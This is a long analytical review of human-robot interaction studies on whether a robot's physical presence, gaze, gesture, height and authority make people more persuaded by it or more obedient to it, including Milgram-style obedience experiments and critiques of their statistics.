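Heterogeneity is even higher in Liang and Nejat's *A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI*, where I² is 97% overall. Yet when they graded the quality of their evidence, they rated inconsistency between the studies as "not serious", which is hard to justify. A positive average is still informative, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a particular robot in a particular job.

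Liang and Nejat were more cautious about publication bias, the tendency for striking results to get published more often than dull ones. A small experiment needs a big difference to reach statistical significance, so if journals and researchers favour significant results, the small experiments that get published will show larger effects than the big ones. Egger's test checks for that pattern, and in Liang and Nejat's data it was strong (p = 0.002). Small studies can show larger effects for other reasons, such as closer supervision by researchers. But the most likely reading is that 0.76 is too high, which is why they lowered their rating of the evidence.

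Esterwood and colleagues ran the same test and found no sign of bias for any of their three outcomes. That is only mildly reassuring, because the test often misses bias with around ten studies.

### No significant difference is not the same as no difference

To show that virtual robots can replace physical ones in research, Esterwood and colleagues would have needed a test of equivalence. In such a test, researchers first decide how large a difference they can ignore, say a correlation of 0.10 in either direction, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation. They then check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside those limits. (The usual version uses a 90% interval, which is a little narrower than the 95% one.)

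None of the three outcomes would pass. The interval for social presence reaches −0.41, which corresponds to a difference of 0.9 standard deviations. If the difference were that large, the average person facing a robot in the room would report more social presence than about 80% of people facing the virtual version.

*Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, a second and more precise analysis released as a preprint in 2025, pooled 30 studies with 1,944 participants to test whether people accept robots more readily when the robots are physically present. Its measures of acceptance include attitudes, trust, enjoyment, anxiety, intention to use a robot and actual use. The average correlation was 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16. This result would narrowly fail an equivalence test with limits of ±0.10 but pass one with limits of ±0.20. Whether positive values favour physical presence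 or its absence, the average difference is unlikely to exceed about a third of a standard deviation.

That is fairly good evidence that presence does not, on average, make people much more accepting of robots. The preprint reports moderate to high heterogeneity that its subgroups could not explain, so presence may still have larger effects in particular settings. It uses the same statistical approach as Esterwood and colleagues and probably includes many of the same experiments, so the two analyses do not independently confirm each other.

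Mara and colleagues' own experiment, which was unusually well controlled, had similar results. At a museum in Austria, 120 people watched a conversation of about four and a half minutes between an actor and Roboy, a child-sized humanoid that a hidden technician operated. One group saw it live. The others watched a recording of it, filmed from where the live audience sat, through a virtual reality headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen. The viewing format affected how immediate the scene felt to people, but had no significant effect on how likeable or eerie they found Roboy, or whether they would want to buy such a robot.

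The researchers planned the sample to detect medium-to-large effects, so they could have missed smaller ones. More importantly, participants only watched Roboy talk to the actor. Roboy never asked them for anything, so nobody had to refuse a robot that was looking at them. The experiment supports using video to study what people think of a robot's design, but it provides little evidence about whether they would obey a robot.

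### Whether any average covers compliance

None of the pooled results measures influence directly. Esterwood and colleagues sorted the outcomes in their literature into 16 groups but pooled only three, which did not include compliance or persuasion. The nearest outcome in the preprint on acceptance is actual use, and someone can use a robot every day without taking its advice. Deng and colleagues grouped compliance with puzzle scores and reaction times under task performance. Li reports that physically present robots were more persuasive, but bases this on the direction of the results and does not estimate the size of the difference.

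Two further meta-analyses, by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, examine whether humanlike design improves people's responses to robots, so they are not direct evidence on physical presence. In the first, from 2021, the benefit of humanlike design did not differ significantly between physical robots and robots that people saw only in pictures, videos or simulations. According to Esterwood and colleagues, the follow-up, *Embodiment matters in social HRI research* (2023), found that physical robots led to better results on objective measures, such as behaviour, but not on subjective ones, such as ratings.

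Taken alone, that summary sounds like proof that presence changes behaviour. But an analysis of this kind asks whether a body changes the benefit of humanlike design, which is a difference between two differences:

(humanlike − machinelike, physical robots) − (humanlike − machinelike, depicted robots)

Humanlike design can increase compliance more for physical robots than for depicted ones even if people comply no more with physical robots overall. Suppose 60% of people comply with a humanlike physical robot and 40% with a machinelike one, while 50% comply with either kind on a screen. Humanlike design adds 20 points for physical robots and nothing for depicted ones, yet average compliance is 50% in both cases. So the finding on objective outcomes suggests that a robot's appearance may affect behaviour more when the robot is physical, but it doesn't establish that presence by itself makes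 people comply.

Liang and Nejat's analysis comes closest to an estimate of influence. Its efficacy category, which includes compliance and the robot's influence on people's decisions, showed an average difference of 0.80 standard deviations in favour of the robot in the room, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.24. But efficacy also includes task performance, mental workload, and how competent and socially present the robot seemed. The average therefore combines results such as children following a sign-language lesson more accurately from a robot in the room with results such as people obeying a robot's request.

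They also report a subgroup for prompting, in which the robot asks people to do something. Its average for efficacy was higher still, at 1.26, but it contains only three studies, and the interval of −1.52 to 4.05 is too wide to be useful.

Four of the 14 studies, as Liang and Nejat describe them, measured compliance or influence on decisions. In two of them, including the Yale study, the robot was more effective when it was in the room. In the other of these two, 60 students matched shapes and heard a Nao robot's feedback on their answers, and they changed their minds more often when the robot was present. The study of robot authority found little or no difference. In the largest of the four, a humanoid called RoboThespian greeted 7,685 visitors to a shopping mall, chatted with them and asked to take their photo. People engaged with it more readily in person than on a screen, but they were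 no more likely to comply.

Counting these four has all the weaknesses of counting 65, but they complicate the idea that presence affects compliance more than it affects belief. Sharing a room with the robot changed students' judgements about shapes, which is closer to belief, but did not get more shoppers to agree to a photo. Posing for a robot is easy to agree to, though, so shoppers in the mall study may have had little reluctance for presence to overcome.

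## Gaze, gesture, distance and size, and when they backfire

A robot in the room can look at someone, gesture, come closer or loom over them. When researchers compare it with a robot on a screen, most of these signals change together, which may be one reason the results vary so much. Other experiments change only one or two signals at a time. Few of these include an on-screen robot for comparison, so they are better evidence of which signals influence people than of which ones need a body.

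### Gesture and gaze

*Designing Persuasive Robots* (Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu, 2012) compared signals from a robot's body with signals from its voice. Thirty-two people ranked items in the desert survival problem, and Wakamaru, a humanoid robot about a metre tall, suggested changes to their rankings. Depending on the group, the robot used an expressive voice, bodily signals such as gestures, both, or neither. People followed its suggestions more often when it used these signals, and bodily signals had more effect than vocal ones.

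This is surprising, because Artstein and colleagues found that a robot had no more influence than a voice on a similar survival problem. Perhaps a body helps only when the robot uses it. But each group had only about eight people, and the bodily signals were tested together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It also didn't include an animated character, which could have made similar gestures.

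Ham, Cuijpers and Cabibihan (2015), in *Combining Robotic Persuasive Strategies*, tested the separate effects of gaze and gesture. In Singapore, a Nao robot told 64 people the fable of the boy who cried wolf, using 21 gestures and eight gaze movements that the researchers had copied from a film of an actor telling the story. People listened in pairs. In half of the sessions the robot looked at each listener for equal time, and in the other half it stared at a point between them. It also gestured in some sessions and kept its arms still in others.

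Afterwards, people rated the boy on nine scales, such as bad to good, from −3 to +3. A lower score means the story's moral against lying had more effect.

| | No gestures | Gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Robot did not look at listeners | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Robot looked at listeners | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The safest reading of Ham and colleagues' study is that a robot weakens its message when it gestures without looking at anyone. They conclude that gaze makes a robot more persuasive, because the average score was 0.26 when it looked at people and 0.61 when it did not (p = 0.03), with lower scores meaning more persuasion. But almost all of that difference comes from the people who saw the robot gesture without looking at them. When the robot kept its arms still, looking at people made it slightly less persuasive, if anything. The robot that both looked and gestured did not do significantly better than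 the one that did neither.

The figures cover only 48 of the 64 listeners because the researchers excluded those who misjudged whether Nao was looking at them. Nao has fixed eyes and can show where it is looking only by turning its head. Excluding people after random assignment can unbalance the groups, but the researchers report the same pattern with everyone included.

Ham and colleagues suggest that listeners who saw gestures but got no eye contact thought the robot was trying to persuade the other person. That explanation doesn't fit the set-up very well, because the robot was looking between the two listeners. They may instead have found it strange that the robot gestured without looking at anyone. People's ratings of the robot, including its likeability and intelligence, did not differ significantly between the versions, so a designer who asked only for opinions of the robot would have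 missed the effect.

Other experiments also support a role for gaze, though they measured different outcomes. Shinozawa and Yamato's robot rabbit significantly influenced people only when it kept facing them. In a 2016 experiment by Wills and colleagues, people gave more readily to charity when a robot head followed human norms for gaze and facial expression than when it did not respond to its surroundings.

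The evidence on memory is mixed. A 2006 study found that people remembered more of a story when the robot telling it looked at them more often, but a 2013 study found that gestures helped memory and gaze did not. Ham and colleagues point out that the robot had two listeners in the 2006 study and only one in the 2013 study. A robot's looking away may affect memory more when it turns to another listener than when it turns to a wall.

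An animated character can gesture as well as a robot can, and it can also look at a single viewer. With two or more viewers, it cannot easily single one out, because a face that looks straight out of a flat screen appears to look at everyone in front of it. A robot can single someone out by turning its head. A body may therefore matter for gaze mainly when several people are present, although Ham and colleagues did not test a screen version.

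### Distance

Closeness is difficult to reproduce on a screen, because a character can grow larger but can't move into the space around a person. *Social robot persuasiveness based on gaze and proximity* describes an experiment set in a shop. People watched a video of a Nao robot that was either near or far and either made eye contact or did not. They liked the robot less when it was close and made eye contact. Between people, standing close and holding eye contact both signal intimacy, and a stranger who does both can seem pushy.

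The experiment is weak evidence about real robots because viewers saw closeness on video rather than experiencing it. They also rated how persuasive the robot seemed and how likely they were to comply, but had no real request to accept or refuse.

People who meet a robot in public can also choose their own distance, which most laboratory studies don't allow. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, put a Nao on a table at a university in New Zealand, where it called out to passers-by. Some turned round and took another route, and others made a detour of more than ten metres to avoid it. Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how hard a robot is to refuse, because a participant seated opposite one can't refuse by staying away.

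Unlike a screen, a robot that comes close enough can also touch people. A 2017 paper reported that a hug from a robot made people more willing to help others.

### Height and overall size

In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of height with a robotic service table on wheels that had no face, voice or arms. A hidden researcher drove it with a PlayStation controller. Adding one box-shaped module raised it from 95 cm to 132 cm without changing the rest of the design.

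Forty-four students at an Israeli university came for what they thought was a ten-minute colour-naming test. When each student had finished, the researcher said the experiment was over and left to arrange the course credit. The table then rolled in, stopped 110 cm from the student's armchair and presented a tablet with a request for volunteers to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. Students could stop after every 25 questions.

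Height made little difference to whether students picked up the tablet (17 of 22 did so with the short robot and 15 of 22 with the tall one), but they answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short robot and 80.6 for the tall one. Between humans, the effect is the opposite, as people tend to comply more with requests from someone tall. Students also reported more discomfort with the tall robot (2.74 on a nine-point scale, against 1.87), and fewer of them spoke well of it in interviews.

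The statistical evidence is borderline. Faber and colleagues report p = 0.05 for both the number of questions and the discomfort, and call both results significant. The test statistics they print correspond to about 0.052 and 0.055, just above the usual threshold. In the interviews, students did not attribute their choice to anything about the robot. They said they wanted to help, were curious or had an exam to study for. People often don't know what influenced them, so the interviews neither support nor rule out an effect of height.

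The experiment also had no group that found the tablet on an ordinary table, so it can't show whether a robot of either height persuaded students to answer more questions than a written note would have.

Earlier studies found advantages for both taller and shorter robots. Faber and colleagues describe a 2013 study of telepresence robots, which let a distant person move around a room and talk to people through a screen on wheels. When the robot was shorter than the person it faced, its operator had less authority and the other person felt more dominant. In a 2009 study, people judged taller humanoid robots to be more conscientious. But a 2016 study found that people preferred talking to a robot below their eye level, and a 2021 study found that shorter robots seemed safer.

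These results may conflict less than they seem to. A telepresence robot's height determines how tall the human speaker seems, so people may respond to it as they would to a tall or short person. With a robot that acts on its own, they may care more about whether it feels safe. The students in the questionnaire study were sitting in armchairs, so the tall table was probably above their eye level and the short one below it. The researchers also suggest that people may have seen the short robot as vulnerable or childlike, but found no sign of this.

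The telepresence result suggests that a screen can convey height if it is placed at the right level in the room. Enlarging the picture, by contrast, had no significant effect in the study with Pearl. Neither finding shows how people would respond to a large robot approaching them. Size might matter more for a machine that could knock a person over than for an image.

### When social signals provoke resistance

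Reactance is the urge to resist when people feel that someone is restricting their freedom to choose. They become irritated, think of counterarguments, and may even do the opposite of what the speaker wants.

Social agency theory, the usual explanation of why lively robots are persuasive, is that signals such as speech and gaze lead people to treat a machine as a partner in conversation. Roubroeks, Ham and Midden argued in *When Artificial Social Agents Try to Persuade People* (2011) that these signals should also make people resist more, because reactance is a social response too. They had already reported in *The Dominant Robot* (2010) that threatening robots cause reactance, especially when the robot's goals differ from the person's.

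Ghazali and colleagues then tested this in *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018). People received persuasive messages from an artificial agent that was not a robot, a robot with a humanlike face that spoke and blinked, or a robot that also moved its head, changed its facial expression and spoke with emotional intonation. Reactance rose with the number of social signals, and the effect was stronger when people felt involved in the task.

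*Poker Face Influence* (2018), a second experiment from the same year, did not find such a steady increase. It compared written advice with the same kind of advice from SociBot, a robot that can display different faces. People showed less reactance to the robot when it used few social signals than to either the text or the more expressive robot. A calm face may soften advice that looks blunt in writing, and an expressive face may add pressure. The experiment did not test that explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the first result, where the agent without a robot body provoked the least resistance.

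The kind of expression matters as well as the amount. *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* recorded the choices people made in a game while a robot, SociBot, gave them advice. The robot persuaded people more, earned more trust and provoked less reactance with upturned eyebrows and lips than with a downturned face.

*Assessing the effect of persuasive robots interactive social cues* (2019) compared a robot that copied people's head movements and praised them at suitable moments with one that moved and praised at random. People who met the responsive robot liked it more and felt less reactance, but they did not comply more often.

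These four experiments suggest that a robot provokes less resistance when its signals are friendly and well timed, and more when they mainly add emphasis. The studies used different tasks, so this is only a plausible guess. The last result also shows that lowering reactance does not guarantee more compliance, perhaps because people who feel no pressure from a robot are comfortable ignoring its advice.

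A character on a screen could produce nearly all of these signals, though not real head movement. SociBot's changing face is already a displayed image. So reactance does not seem to require a body, although a robot in the room might make it stronger.

### When people suspect a motive

People tend to discount what a seller says when they notice an attempt to sell them something. In doing so, they draw on what they know about sales tactics, which marketing researchers call "persuasion knowledge". *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (2025) reports five experiments on whether people also apply this knowledge to robots in shops. The experiments varied whether the salesclerk was a human or a robot, whether it was trying to persuade, and what the robot looked like. When the aim was to persuade, humanlike robot salesclerks seemed less sincere, which affected customers'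 attitudes and behaviour.

This result complicates the theory that social presence makes robots more persuasive. A robot that seems more like a social being can also seem more like a salesperson, so the same humanlike robot might do well when it gives directions but badly when it recommends an expensive phone.

Generosity can cause suspicion too. Vonasch and colleagues found that people are less likely to accept a cookie from a stranger who also offers to pay them $2 for eating it. They argue that people expect others to look after their own interests. When an offer breaks that expectation and the stranger gives no good reason for it, people imagine a drawback that would explain it, such as poison or a prank. The researchers call these drawbacks phantom costs.

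In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun and colleagues repeated the cookie experiment with a Nao as well as a man in his twenties. In one part, 466 Americans read about the offer online, saw a photo of the man or the robot, and said whether they would eat the cookie. In the other, 224 people, nearly all students, met the man or the robot on campus in New Zealand without knowing they were in a study. A hidden operator controlled the robot. The man and the robot both said the cookies were left over from a meal with friends.

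The model that the researchers fitted to their data implies these rates of acceptance:

| Who made the offer | Cookie alone | Cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, photo online | 26% | 12% |
| Robot, photo online | 53% | 40% |
| Man, in person | 65% | 24% |
| Robot, in person | 61% | 30% |

The money lowered acceptance in every row. For the robot, acceptance fell by 13 percentage points online and 31 in person. People may be more suspicious of a robot they meet in person, but the difference between the two drops has a 95% interval of roughly −4 to +39 points, so the gap may be due to chance.

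The robot got about the same response in person as in a photo, with no significant difference for either offer. Only the man did better in person. Many people online said they would refuse food from a stranger, but people on campus hardly ever gave that reason. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of physical presence, because the two parts also differed in country, age group, setting and whether there was a real cookie to eat.

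Another problem with the robot's 61% rate is that it leaves out people who saw or heard the robot and kept walking. Lebrun and colleagues counted 388 of them, compared with 17 who noticed the man and kept walking. People filling in an online form had to choose an answer, but people on campus could give none. If everyone who kept walking counts as a refusal, about 10% of people accepted an offer from the robot and about 38% accepted one from the man. Some may not have realised that the robot was talking to them, although the researchers counted only people who visibly noticed it.

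A small robot that called out in a busy building was very easy to refuse. The people who walked past it tell us at least as much about whether a body makes a machine harder to refuse as those who stopped. Besides those who ignored it, twenty-one people took cookies without permission, and eight repeatedly pressed its power button. When it told people to stop, many were amused and carried on, though nobody treated the man this way.

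People who did consider the paid offer were less suspicious of the robot than of the man. Online, they rated their agreement that the agent had hidden reasons on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.08 for the man and 3.97 for the robot. Some said a robot would not poison them. Others worried about the human who had made the cookies and put the robot there, and some pointed out that robots don't eat or have friends.

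A follow-up experiment examined where people direct that suspicion. Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car listed at $31,500. A salesman or a Nao robot offered it for either $29,900 or $5,000. The scenario described the seller as either highly capable and free to set prices, or limited in competence and in need of the manager's approval.

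People were less suspicious of the robot than of the salesman because they thought it was less self-interested. But they also suspected the car and the dealership's manager, so a harmless-looking robot did not remove suspicion of the company. The huge discount made people more suspicious but also more willing to buy. Saving more than $25,000 apparently outweighed the worry, while $2 for eating a cookie did not. People may therefore comply despite their suspicion if the offer is good enough to be worth the risk.

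These experiments and the ones on sales robots in shops can both be right, even though one set finds that humanlike robots seem less sincere and the other finds that a robot seems less selfish than a man. People may trust a machine that looks like a simple tool because they assume it has no motives. The more it resembles a human salesperson, the easier it is to imagine that it has a salesperson's motives. If so, humanlike features could remove one of the few advantages a robot has as a seller. Nobody has tested this by having a plain robot and a very humanlike one make the same generous offer.

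### Which signals need a body

A 2010 experiment by Vossen, Ham and Midden comes closest to testing what a body adds to other signals. As Ham and colleagues describe it, the agent had either a robot's body or an ordinary computer case, and it delivered its persuasive messages either by voice or by changing a light. The voice and the robot's body each made the agent more persuasive, but an agent with both was no more persuasive than an agent with one. Ham and colleagues suggest that a single social signal may be enough to make people respond socially. If so, a body would add much more to a silent device than to one that already talks.

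An expressive voice doesn't require a visible character. Facial expressions, gestures and eye contact with one viewer do, but they don't require a physical body. Coming closer and touching someone require a machine in the room. Height and the ability to look at one person in a group seem to fall in between, because they depend on where a face is and which way it turns, and a screen on a moving stand can provide some of that.

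The drawbacks can occur with even less embodiment. People suspected a hidden cost after reading a short text with a photo, and written advice provoked more reactance than a robot with a calm face did. A company that replaced its robot with an animated salesperson would probably still face both problems.

To test whether a body makes a particular signal stronger, researchers would have to turn the signal on and off for both a robot in the room and a matching character on a screen. The body's extra effect is how much more the signal changes people's responses to the robot than to the character.

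Shinozawa and Yamato did half of this test when they stopped their robot from following people with its head, but they did not do the same with the animated rabbit. The complete test would need many more people than most of these experiments had, because it measures a difference between two differences. With four groups of equal size, the uncertainty in that measurement is about 1.4 times the uncertainty in a comparison between two of the groups.

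## Orders and repeated urging from robots

In most of the experiments so far, the robot stopped asking once a person refused, whereas teachers, nurses, guards and managers often ask again. Researchers have also put robots in positions of authority and had them insist, to find out how long people keep refusing.

Many of these experiments borrow from Stanley Milgram, an American psychologist who studied obedience at Yale University in the 1960s. FORRT's textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority* describes the set-up. Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of learning and memory. Each volunteer played the teacher, and an experimenter in a grey lab coat told them to give a learner electric shocks. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter urged them on with a fixed series of increasingly firm prompts. In one version, according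 to The Psychologist, 26 of 40 people continued to the strongest shock.

Milgram also found that people obeyed more when the experimenter was physically close. If people treat robots the same way, they should find it harder to refuse a robot in the room than one on video. Only one of the experiments below tested this directly.

### A coach who wants more practice

That experiment is the first of two in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring et al., 2021). Young adults at an American university searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles, a difficult and tedious task that replaced the shocks. The researchers told them to practise until they felt ready for a test, and a coach called Alex gave feedback after each image.

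The coach was a woman following a script, a Nao robot, or a Roomba robot vacuum that the researchers had disguised with a printed shell and a camera. The coach either sat beside the participant or appeared on a monitor by live video from the next room, which made six groups of ten people. Both robots used the same synthetic voice and ran without a hidden operator.

There was actually no test. The researchers wanted to know how long people would continue after deciding to stop. Participants could press a button at any time to move on, but the first four times they did so, the coach urged them to keep practising. The coach asked politely the first time, and the fourth time told them that more practice was "absolutely essential". The fifth press ended the session. The prompts became firmer but no more convincing, because in the last two the coach conceded that the person was already doing well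 enough. Participants also saw invented scores that were always just above the pass mark.

On average, people practised for about nine minutes before first asking to move on. The table shows how long they continued after that and how many more images they examined. It also includes the second experiment, with cadets at the United States Air Force Academy.

| Coach | Civilians: extra seconds | Civilians: extra images | Cadets: extra seconds | Cadets: extra images |
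|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,292 | 86 | 1,656 | 121 |
| Nao | 574 | 28 | 527 | 29 |
| Modified Roomba | 588 | 32 | 685 | 42 |
| Baxter | not tested | not tested | 469 | 33 |

The civilians gave the human coach more than twice as much extra time as either robot. They still gave the robots nearly ten extra minutes, or about two and a half minutes per prompt. They searched the images as carefully when a robot prompted them as when the human did. Some talked back to the robot, occasionally in strong language, but carried on searching.

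It is hard to know how much of those ten minutes was due to the robots because, as Haring and colleagues acknowledge, the study had no group coached only by a voice and no group without a coach. Some people might have gone back to practising if the computer had just displayed a message telling them to.

The researchers did compare coaches in the room with coaches on video. People continued for an average of 936 seconds with a coach in the room and 700 seconds with one on video, a difference of almost four minutes (p = 0.054). Adjusting for how long each person had practised before first asking to stop lowered the p-value to 0.047. Only the second p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the two are practically equal as evidence. The number of extra images did not differ significantly (p = 0.18).

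A third of the people in each of these averages had the human coach rather than a robot, so the 236-second difference is an average of three differences, one for each coach. The result would be the same if being in the room made a difference of about 709 seconds for the human coach and none for either robot. The researchers found no significant difference between coaches in the effect of presence (p = 0.22), but with ten people per group they could easily have missed one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that coaches are harder to refuse in person, and even weaker evidence that this is true of robots.

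The researchers excluded seven people who did not finish within the hour and two whose results were extreme. The seven who ran out of time may have obeyed longest. If more of them came from some groups than from others, excluding them could have hidden part of the effect of presence or exaggerated it.

The 91 cadets in the second experiment all had a coach in the room, so it provides no further evidence on whether physical presence matters. The researchers added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall, because they suspected that the first two robots had been too small and cute to get people to obey. Baxter did no better than the two smaller robots, which fits the mixed evidence on height.

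The cadets gave the robots about as much extra time as the civilians had (561 seconds on average, against 581), although the researchers had also expected cadets to be more obedient because they live under a strict chain of command. The cadets gave the human coach even more extra time than they gave the robots. This coach was a fourth-year cadet, and most people in the academy's participant pool were in their first year, so part of the coach's advantage may have come from seniority.

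### Renaming files for a robot

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, used an even duller task: participants at the University of Manitoba in Canada changed file extensions from "jpg" to "png" by hand. The first batch had 10 files, the next 50, then 100, and later batches grew to as many as 5,000. Nobody told participants how many batches there would be. The experimenter was either a human in a lab coat or a Nao robot called Jim, which a hidden operator controlled. When participants tried to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue. The session ended after 80 minutes or once the participant had objected five times.

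IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 86% of people finished a pointless 80-minute job when a human gave the orders, and 46% did when a robot gave them. The researchers had told everyone twice that they could quit whenever they liked. The robot was small and childlike, and had no power to make people continue.

Some participants may have carried on because they wanted to help the researchers, though they would still count as obeying the robot. The researchers had introduced Jim as an advanced robot that they were helping the engineering department to test. Cormier and colleagues note that people may see a person as the authority instead of the robot, which here could mean the researchers responsible for it. Other people may assume that a robot making a strange request is malfunctioning, which gives them an excuse to ignore it that they wouldn't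 have with a human.

The Manitoba group then varied the robot's body. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) presents the results together.

| Experimenter | Share who continued to the end |
|---|---|
| Human | 86% |
| Nao | 46% |
| Disc-shaped Roomba | 38% |
| Computer server with sounds and lights | 50% |

The rates for the human and the Nao are identical to those from 2013, so the 2016 paper probably reuses the earlier data and should not count as a second confirmation. Only the last two rows are new. A computer server with no face, arms or gaze did about as well as the humanoid. The researchers found no significant effect of the robot's form and suggest that its perceived authority may matter more.

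The server is the most interesting case for judging what a body adds, because it was close to being just a voice from a box. The result with the server suggests that a robot doesn't need a humanlike body to keep people working. But the server was still a machine in the room, and none of these experiments tested a robot on a screen or a voice alone, so they can't show whether people would have stopped sooner if the orders had come from a laptop.

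Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* (2015), also tested whether it mattered who seemed to control the robot. One group believed the robot acted on its own, and another believed a person controlled it remotely. People protested less to the apparently autonomous robot, but the researchers found no effect on how many obeyed. If people were obeying the human behind the robot, more of them should arguably have obeyed when they believed it had an operator. But the experiment had 32 participants spread over several versions of the robot, so it could have detected only a very large difference.

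Maj and colleagues repeated the task in Poland with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot on wheels, and published the results in 2025. SWPS University, where they work, reports that 63% of people obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human. This gap is much smaller than the one in Manitoba, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to tell why. Pepper is larger than a Nao, for example, and people may have become more used to taking instructions from machines since 2013.

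People also did less work for the robot. They renamed an average of 224 files for it, compared with 355 for the human, and took 82 seconds per file, compared with 23. (Renaming 224 files at 82 seconds each would take about five hours, so the figure for speed is probably an average of each person's own average, which a few very slow workers could have inflated.) Someone who keeps working but does so very slowly is partly refusing, and a count of who obeyed would not show this. The radar experiments did not show the same loss of effort, perhaps because their participants expected a test.

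A robot that pressures people to continue a task may sometimes help them. Young and Cormier (2014), in *Can robots be managers, too?*, suggest using this kind of pressure in rehabilitation and training, where people often benefit from doing more than they want to.

### Shocks and embarrassing orders

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, returned to Milgram's original procedure. A professor ordered twenty people to give electric shocks to someone in the next room, and a humanoid robot gave another twenty the same order. Ethical rules now limit such experiments, so the shock machine had only ten buttons and stopped at a supposed 150 volts, as Science in Poland explains. About 90% of each group pressed all ten.

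The similar obedience rates don't establish that the robot had as much authority as the professor. If 18 of 20 people obeyed in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −19 to +19 percentage points. The same research group had also found 90% obedience in an earlier study with a human experimenter. As with the simple book-moving requests, almost everyone obeyed, which left little room for a difference to show. The experiment also didn't test a screen or voice version, which might have produced 90% obedience too.

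Pressing ten shock buttons takes a few minutes, and each step is only slightly worse than the last, whereas eighty minutes of boring file renaming gives people time to reconsider and many chances to stop. A robot may get as much obedience as a human when people have to decide quickly in an unfamiliar situation, but less when they have time to resist. Alternatively, many participants may not have believed the shocks were real. Doliński and Grzyb have themselves questioned how realistic such experiments seem to participants.

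An agent without a body can also get people to do unpleasant things. In 2019 Schneeberger and colleagues asked people to carry out up to 18 increasingly stressful and embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse, dancing the chicken dance and putting a condom on a banana. The instructions came from either an animated character or a human on a video call. About 45% of people completed all 18 tasks, with no difference between the two instructors, and levels of shame and stress were also similar. The robots in the file-renaming and shock experiments were all in the room, while both instructors here were on a screen, so nobody knows whether a robot in the room would have persuaded more than 45%.

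### A guard without an introduction

Chang, Rea and colleagues point out in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025) that the robots in the coaching and file-renaming experiments got their authority from a human researcher, who had introduced each one as the coach or the experimenter. Similarly, an android built to look like a famous professor got people to take a USB key from a hidden box and to shred documents, but it relied on people knowing about the professor's achievements. They contrast these cases with a robot that had no such backing and was ignored when it asked people to keep a safe distance from each other.

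A 2018 field experiment shows that a robot can get more compliance than that without anyone introducing it. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) attributes the experiment to Agrawal and Williams. On two Sunday afternoons, a PR2, a large wheeled robot with two arms, stood in front of one of the main exits of a public building. It told anyone who approached that the exit was closed and that they should use another one 30 metres away. The people it spoke to had not signed up for an experiment, and the robot worked without an operator.

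In the first part, the robot spoke in a low voice and held a sign saying the exit was closed. Twenty-nine of 37 people (78%) went to the other door. In the second part, it had no sign, but if someone kept coming, it raised its body and spread its arms. People rated this version more aggressive (2.35 against 1.73 on a five-point scale), and 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed it.

People therefore obeyed the more forceful robot less, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +37 points, and the missing sign could explain the difference as well as the arms could. This comparison provides no evidence that looming over people helped.

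The researchers argued that people obeyed because they trusted the robot, not because it scared them. Their main evidence was that those who obeyed scored higher on a question about safety (2.92, against 2.33 for those who did not), but the difference was not statistically significant. Also, on the printed questionnaire, a score of 5 means "extremely unsafe". If people read the scale that way, those who obeyed felt less safe, which would suggest that they were intimidated.

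People who obeyed the guard rated it 2.74 for humanlikeness and the rest rated it 2.55, an even smaller difference that was also not significant. McClurg still reads the experiment as showing that people comply more with a guard they see as humanlike.

The experiment also did not compare the robot with a loudspeaker, a screen or a sign on the door. People readily believe that an exit is closed, and a 30-metre detour takes little effort, so many might have obeyed a paper sign. The robot stood in front of both the door and the button that opened it, so people who ignored it had to reach around a large machine with moving arms. Only a body can obstruct people in this way, but the obstruction works without any authority.

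### When authority makes a robot less persuasive

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, found that putting a robot in charge made it less persuasive. They distinguished between formal and real authority. According to U of T Engineering News' *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, formal authority comes from a role, such as being someone's boss, teacher or parent, while real authority comes from controlling what happens to people, for example by giving rewards and punishments.

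Thirty-two people did difficult memory and attention tasks with a Pepper robot in the room. They gave an initial answer, heard the robot's suggestion and then gave a final answer, so the researchers could measure how much the robot influenced them. For half the participants, Pepper had formal authority because it ran the experiment alone, calling them in when they knocked and telling them to sit down. For the other half, Saunderson ran the experiment and introduced Pepper as a helper. To vary real authority, the robot offered everyone money for correct answers in one round and threatened to take money away for wrong ones in another.

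Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that the robot Pepper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women when it acted as a helper. When it acted as the experimenter, it persuaded only about 45% of women and 25% of men. With only 16 people in each role, this difference between men and women could easily be chance. Pepper also had more influence when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties.

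Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people did not accept the robot as a legitimate authority, that its behaviour seemed dominant, or that it threatened their autonomy, which would be a form of reactance. Saunderson, who watched by camera, saw that most people looked uncomfortable at first when they found no human in the room. The study can't separate these explanations, and because every participant met the robot in person, it can't show whether they depend on a body.

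This result is compatible with the obedience experiments. Cormier and Maj each compared a robot in charge with a human in charge, but neither tested the same robot as a colleague, so their experiments can't show that authority helped the robot. A friendly robot helper that kept asking might have got more than 46% of people to finish renaming files.

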